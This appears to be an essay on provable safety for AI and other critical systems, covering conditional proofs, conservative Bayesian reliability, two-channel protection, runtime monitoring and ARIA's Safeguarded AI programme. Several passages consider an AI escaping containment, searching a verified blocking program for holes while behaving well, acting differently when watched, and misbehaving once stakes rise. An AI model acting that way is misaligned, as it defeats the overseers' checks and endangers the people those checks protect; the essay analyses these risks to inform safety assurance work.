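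Many premises say that something holds for every input, and passing a finite number of random tests doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. Suppose a valve controller misbehaves on one of the 2⁶⁴ possible commands. Three million random commands would have about a one in six trillion chance of including it, but an attacker who has read the code could trigger the fault on the first attempt.

The same arithmetic applies to testing the system directly. Suppose a plant should release gas in fewer than one run in a million, and a proof shows that the plant meets this limit if its pressure sensor gives a badly wrong reading in fewer than one run in a million. Testing either claim takes three million trials. But if a run of the plant takes a day and an independent test of the sensor takes a second, testing the plant would take more than 8,000 years and testing the sensor about 35 days.

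The proof also helps if other plants have already used the same sensor for years, or if engineers can test the sensor before there is any gas in the tank. Testing in advance matters most for a dangerous AI. A developer can test the containment hardware before switching the AI on, since nobody can let the AI try to escape three million times to find out how often it would succeed.

A proof can also make evidence of safety harder to get. A developer can easily check whether a robot stays in its room for an hour. If the developer relies instead on a proof that it will stay there given that it has no hidden goals, they have to test for hidden goals, which nobody knows how to do.

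A premise that looks harmless, such as the independence of two redundant components, can take as much testing as the system itself. Suppose the target is one joint failure in a million uses. If the components are independent, about 3,000 trials of each are enough, compared with about three million trials of the whole system. But 3,000 trials would probably miss a shared fault that disables both components once in 100,000 uses. Ruling out such faults by testing alone takes millions of trials of the two components together. Engineers can avoid those trials only if they have other reasons to believe the components are independent, such as separate power supplies.

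### The probability of perfection

Aircraft regulators require far more safety than flight tests alone can demonstrate. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) cites the requirement that no catastrophic failure should be expected in the entire lifetime of all aircraft of one type. Those aircraft could make 100 million to a billion flights, while flight tests before certification might provide only 1,000. A failure rate of one in a million flights would probably go unnoticed in those tests, but would make a crash practically certain over a billion flights.

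Regulators also look at how engineers specified, wrote and reviewed the software. The most critical aircraft software has to meet 71 such objectives, and the least critical of the four levels that Rushby and colleagues list has to meet 26. This work doesn't measure a failure rate. In their account, it supports a credence that the software has no dangerous faults at all. If that credence is *c*, and faulty software fails with probability *f* on each flight, the chance of *n* flights without a failure is

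*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *f*)ⁿ.

The first term doesn't shrink as *n* grows. With a credence of 0.99 that the software is free of such faults, the chance of a clean record is at least 0.99, even over a billion flights.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call software "perfect" if it will never fail critically, however long it runs. They prefer the word to "correct" because correct software meets its specification, and the specification might be wrong. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, describes the probability of perfection as a bridge between formal verification and reliability. A conditional guarantee can supply this probability. If the premise and the conditions outside the theorem all hold, the software is perfect, so the doubt about perfection is at most the sum of the doubts about the premise and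 each of those conditions.

Tests can then reduce the remaining doubt. Suppose an assessor starts with a credence of 0.9 in perfection and has no firm view about how often the software would fail if it were faulty. It passes *n* tests, and *n* more uses lie ahead. Conservative Bayesian inference looks for the failure rate that makes the prediction worst. Let *u* be the chance that software with that failure rate would get through *n* uses. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the next *n* uses go well is

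(0.9 + 0.1*u*²)/(0.9 + 0.1*u*).

A fault will rarely cause a failure if *u* is close to 1, and the tests would almost certainly have exposed it if *u* is close to 0. The worst case is in between, at *u* ≈ 0.487, where the probability of no failure in the next *n* uses is 0.974. So the tests reduce the probability of a failure in those uses from as much as 0.1 to at most 0.026, whatever the failure rate of faulty software.

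For a general starting credence *c*, the same calculation gives 2√*c*/(1 + √*c*):

| Credence in perfection before the tests | Lowest chance that the next *n* uses go well |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.974 |
| 0.99 | 0.9975 |

The first row allows for an assessor so convinced of a high failure rate that a test run without failures would hardly change their mind. An assessor who thinks all failure rates are equally likely and perfection is impossible would get about one half. In both cases, the tests support much less than they do when combined with a good argument for perfection.

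In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) solve the general problem, in which the assessor can also state credences for ranges of failure rates and the software may have failed some tests. They warn that software failures are often correlated, and that even small departures from independence can change the results significantly. The starting credence is also hard to justify. Rushby and colleagues suggest asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that passed the same checks would ever fail, or counting how many have failed. They admit that both approaches have weaknesses. For a new kind of AI, there also aren't 100 earlier systems to count.

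When many more uses lie ahead than the tests covered, the tests add little confidence. Rushby and colleagues therefore think certifiers need confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft of the type are flying. A clean record then supports confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet, and so on. The design is just as likely to have a fault, but a frequent fault will probably show up while the fleet is small, and engineers can then ground the aircraft and repair the software. A developer whose first failure would be irreversible doesn't get this benefit.

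### Combining a tested system with a proved one

Littlewood's interest in perfection came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for a credible claim of perfection, so it was allowed to fail up to once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

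Littlewood and Rushby show how to combine a complex channel, A, with a simple one, B, that might be perfect. They assume cautiously that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The reactor is then in danger only if A fails and B is imperfect. If assessors know both probabilities, they can multiply them, because A's failure on a given demand is then independent of whether B is perfect. They can't do this with the failure rates of two ordinary channels, because a demand that is hard for one is probably hard for the other.

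In practice the assessors' doubts about A and B might have a common source, such as a misunderstood requirement. Littlewood and Rushby suggest adding one in 100,000 for this. If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the total is at most

1/100,000 + 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 2/100,000.

Testing the whole system to this level would take about 150,000 failure-free trials, but testing A takes only about 3,000. The proof and the other analysis of B have to justify the 1% figure. If B fails even once in testing, it isn't perfect and the engineers have to replace it.

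AI developers might want to use this arrangement with an AI as channel A and a simple verified program that blocks dangerous actions as channel B. But the multiplication assumes that A is no more likely to fail when B is imperfect. An AI that looks for holes in the blocking program might behave well until it finds one. Its good record in tests would then not lower the limit on the risk below 1%, the chance that B is imperfect.

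### Monitoring a premise during operation

A premise can be true when engineers prove the theorem and become false later. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for ARIA's research programme of the same name, proposes checking during operation whether observations still fit the mathematical model. Some of the systems it describes have a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, and one certificate covers all three together.

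Suppose a tank is safe up to 10 bar, and a theorem guarantees that its pressure stays at or below 9 bar if it never rises faster than 0.1 bar per second. Engineers add a monitor that detects any faster rise and shuts the inlet, which takes three seconds in total. If the pressure suddenly starts rising at *r* bar per second, it can reach at most 9 + 3*r* bar, so the tank is safe if *r* is at most 1/3. The engineers can now rely on the weaker premise that the rate never exceeds 1/3 bar per second, but they also have to assume that the monitor and the inlet valve work.

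This is possible only if the premise visibly fails before any harm occurs. Even Goldbach's conjecture meets this condition, because a second, faster computer could search ahead of the valve machine and cut the machine's power if it found a counterexample. Hardness assumptions don't meet it, because an attacker who can break a cipher may keep that secret. Premises about an AI's goals may not meet it either, if the AI can tell that someone is watching.

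The response to an alarm must also be safe without the premise that has just failed. Closing an inlet is safe, but an aircraft can't just stop in flight. A monitor that checks once a second and wrongly reports a failure once in a million checks will raise a false alarm about every 12 days, and operators may learn to ignore it. After a real alarm, the theorem doesn't support the safety claim until engineers restore the premise or prove safety from a weaker one. The same is true for every other system that relied on that premise in similar conditions.

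Monitoring also depends on people continuing to do it. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich, drawing on Nancy Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*, describes safety as something an organisation must maintain by investigating anomalies and near misses. The biggest threats are often budget cuts, layoffs and staff turnover, which no theorem about the machine covers.

### The premises of Guaranteed Safe AI

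The framework that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024 shows where the burden of evidence goes. Its world model, specification and verifier each bring a premise that needs a different kind of test:

| Component | Premise | How people can test it | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | The world stays within the model's predictions or bounds | Compare predictions with observations | Effects of actions that nobody has tried |
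| Specification | Meeting it rules out the harms that matter | Examine edge cases and counterexamples | Harms that nobody thought of |
| Verifier | It accepts only valid certificates | Use several independent checkers and attack them | Bugs that only a skilled attacker would find |

Better AI makes proofs easier to produce but helps less with the first two premises. Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on specifications and the assumptions around them as AI systems take over the search for proofs, so the programme also funds tools that help people audit both.

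David Manheim applied the approach to self-driving cars in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*. The car would run on a verified operating-system kernel, which rules out certain software errors. Engineers would estimate the sensors' failure rates using ordinary reliability engineering. A neural network could do the driving, but a simple verified program would block any action that breaks the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules. According to a published proof, a car that follows these rules won't cause an accident if other road users behave as the model assumes.

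Near a pedestrian, for example, the car must be able to stop at least 50 centimetres away, even if it first accelerates for a short response time. Suppose it is travelling at 10 metres per second, accelerates at 2 m/s² for half a second and then brakes at 6 m/s². It covers 5.3 metres before braking and 10.1 metres while braking, so it needs almost 16 metres, including the 50-centimetre margin. If ice reduces the braking to 2 m/s², it needs about 36 metres. The rule is equally valid in both cases, but on ice, a car that assumes dry-road braking will hit a pedestrian 20 metres away.

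One commenter raised this problem and others, such as a car that misreads the layout of the road, and called the original description a "total misrepresentation". Manheim had written that such cars would have accidents only if their sensors were wrong, and changed "have" to "cause". The new claim is much weaker, because it doesn't rule out accidents where the car isn't at fault, such as hitting a child who runs out from behind a van. Manheim defends the new claim as the right standard for driving, since no car can both reach its destination and avoid every pedestrian who jumps in front of it, but agrees that more capable systems would need much stronger guarantees.

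Another commenter expected the blocking program either to be so strict that the car couldn't drive well, or to allow actions that nobody could prove safe. Manheim replied that it would mostly need to limit the car's speed, which is easy to check. That is plausible only if the car has already recognised what is around it. Dietterich doubted that anyone could guarantee this, because a perception system must detect anything unlike what it was trained on, and concluded that "safety in an open world cannot be proved". Manheim accepted this as a general claim, but not as an objection to the narrower goal. Dietterich also proposed the phrase "provable safety modulo assumptions", which Manheim added to the title. He suggested measuring progress by how far researchers can reduce the assumptions.

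### Can anyone model the physical world?

Andrew Dickson objected more broadly that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like the complete symbolic rules needed to prove such theorems. A defender who has worked with Max Tegmark on provable safety replied that known physics covers everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineers can design systems to make proofs about them feasible.

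Known physical laws are of limited use if nobody can calculate with them. One participant estimated that supercomputers could apply the theory of quarks directly to about two of the particles in an atomic nucleus, and an oxygen nucleus has 16. Another doubted that someone who knew only quantum field theory could predict the details of how water freezes. Engineers instead use models fitted to observations. This answers part of Dickson's objection, because a world model's predictions only have to hold, within a stated margin, in the conditions where people will use it. The model doesn't have to follow from fundamental physics.

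A harder problem is how much the model has to include. A programmer can prove that a program resists a given class of attacks, because the proof is mainly about that program. To prove that it will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server somewhere else on the internet, the programmer would need a model of every such server. Proving that a new piece of DNA can't harm anyone would require a model of human biology. Manheim suggests avoiding this by proving that an AI follows a rule, for instance that it never materially helps anyone make a biological weapon, and accepting that it will refuse many harmless requests. This makes the world model smaller but makes the guarantee depend more on the premise that obeying the rule prevents the harm.

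Ammann's plan responds to these difficulties partly by choosing easier targets. It starts with cybersecurity, where much of the system's environment is also software. For scientific models, such as climate models, it suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. It also calls for formal models that can represent uncertainty nobody can express as a single probability. These are sensible choices, but success with software will be weak evidence that anyone can write an adequate model of biology or human behaviour.

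### ARIA's programme in 2026

ARIA launched the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy grids and clinical trials. It hoped this would help build a consensus for deploying powerful AI only through a verified "gatekeeper".

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have given £18 million to one organisation to develop the necessary machine learning. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, so many of the required abilities would probably be developed without the programme's help. The money went to open-source tools for modelling and proof. Ammann has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, and ARIA has dropped the planned second phase of applications to physical systems.

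Some premises of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme have failed. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress falsified the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient and is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA's current call for proposals asks teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, under clearly stated assumptions. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team attacks each verified system. Each team will receive £2.5 million to £3.5 million, with decisions due on 30 November 2026, according to *ARIA*, a notice about the call from Innovate UK Business Connect. In mid-November, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* still listed the winners of an earlier call as unannounced,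 so there are no results yet.

The attacks are a good way to test the premises, because a skilled attacker looks for the rare inputs that random testing misses. In HACMS, an earlier programme run by the US military research agency DARPA, verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter that can carry a crew. This supports the claim that verification can make software much harder to attack. But the effort needed for such proofs has historically grown steeply with system size, and ARIA is betting that AI can change this.

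### Proof or trial and correction

Some critics think proofs are the wrong goal altogether, including the commenter on DragonGod's post who preferred repeated trial and correction. In a 2019 exchange, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected for a different reason: a proof is only one of many ways to become confident of something. Shah can be confident of boarding a flight without a proof, and without first missing several flights to learn how.

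Shah thought the best argument for proofs was that nothing else can give confidence against an adversary optimising against you, and considered this somewhat true in computer security. But other methods might give enough confidence that an AI won't become such an adversary. The other participant replied that nobody knows which principles make informal confidence reliable, so we can't tell when it is justified. Informal reasoning might work for early systems but fail for ones far more intelligent than people.

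The flight example doesn't transfer well to superhuman AI. Millions of people board flights every day, so Shah's confidence rests on an enormous number of trials, even if most were other people's, and nobody has that kind of record for superhuman AI. The reply has a weakness too, because people also judge informally whether a theorem's premises are true. A proof is an improvement only if these judgements are more reliable for X than for S.

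Supporters of trial and correction would have to show that failures will be visible and survivable, and that what developers learn from one generation of AI applies to the next. Even if ten generations in a row turn out to be safe, and we treat them as independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance that the next one is unsafe is still about 26%. The July 2026 breach of OpenAI's test environment is evidence for both sides. Testing had failed to predict it, but people noticed the attack and could learn from it, and the strategy works as long as failures stay that small.

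People who rely on informal confidence would have to show that their judgements are well calibrated for new kinds of AI, including systems that might be trying to mislead them. They could record predictions of how each new model will behave and compare them with what it does. Good results would support the method for similar models, but they couldn't rule out a model that behaves well at first and misbehaves once the stakes are high enough.

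Supporters of proofs would need a theorem whose safety claim covers the harms people fear, and whose premises are more credible than that claim or easier to test. The premises would have to stay true even if a capable AI tried to make them false, and the theorem would have to be ready before developers deploy the system. DragonGod argues that theory matters most when there will be few attempts, which explains why such a theorem would be valuable but doesn't make one more likely to exist. HACMS met most of these requirements for software that people wrote to be verifiable. Nobody has yet met even the first requirement for a general-purpose AI acting in the physical world.
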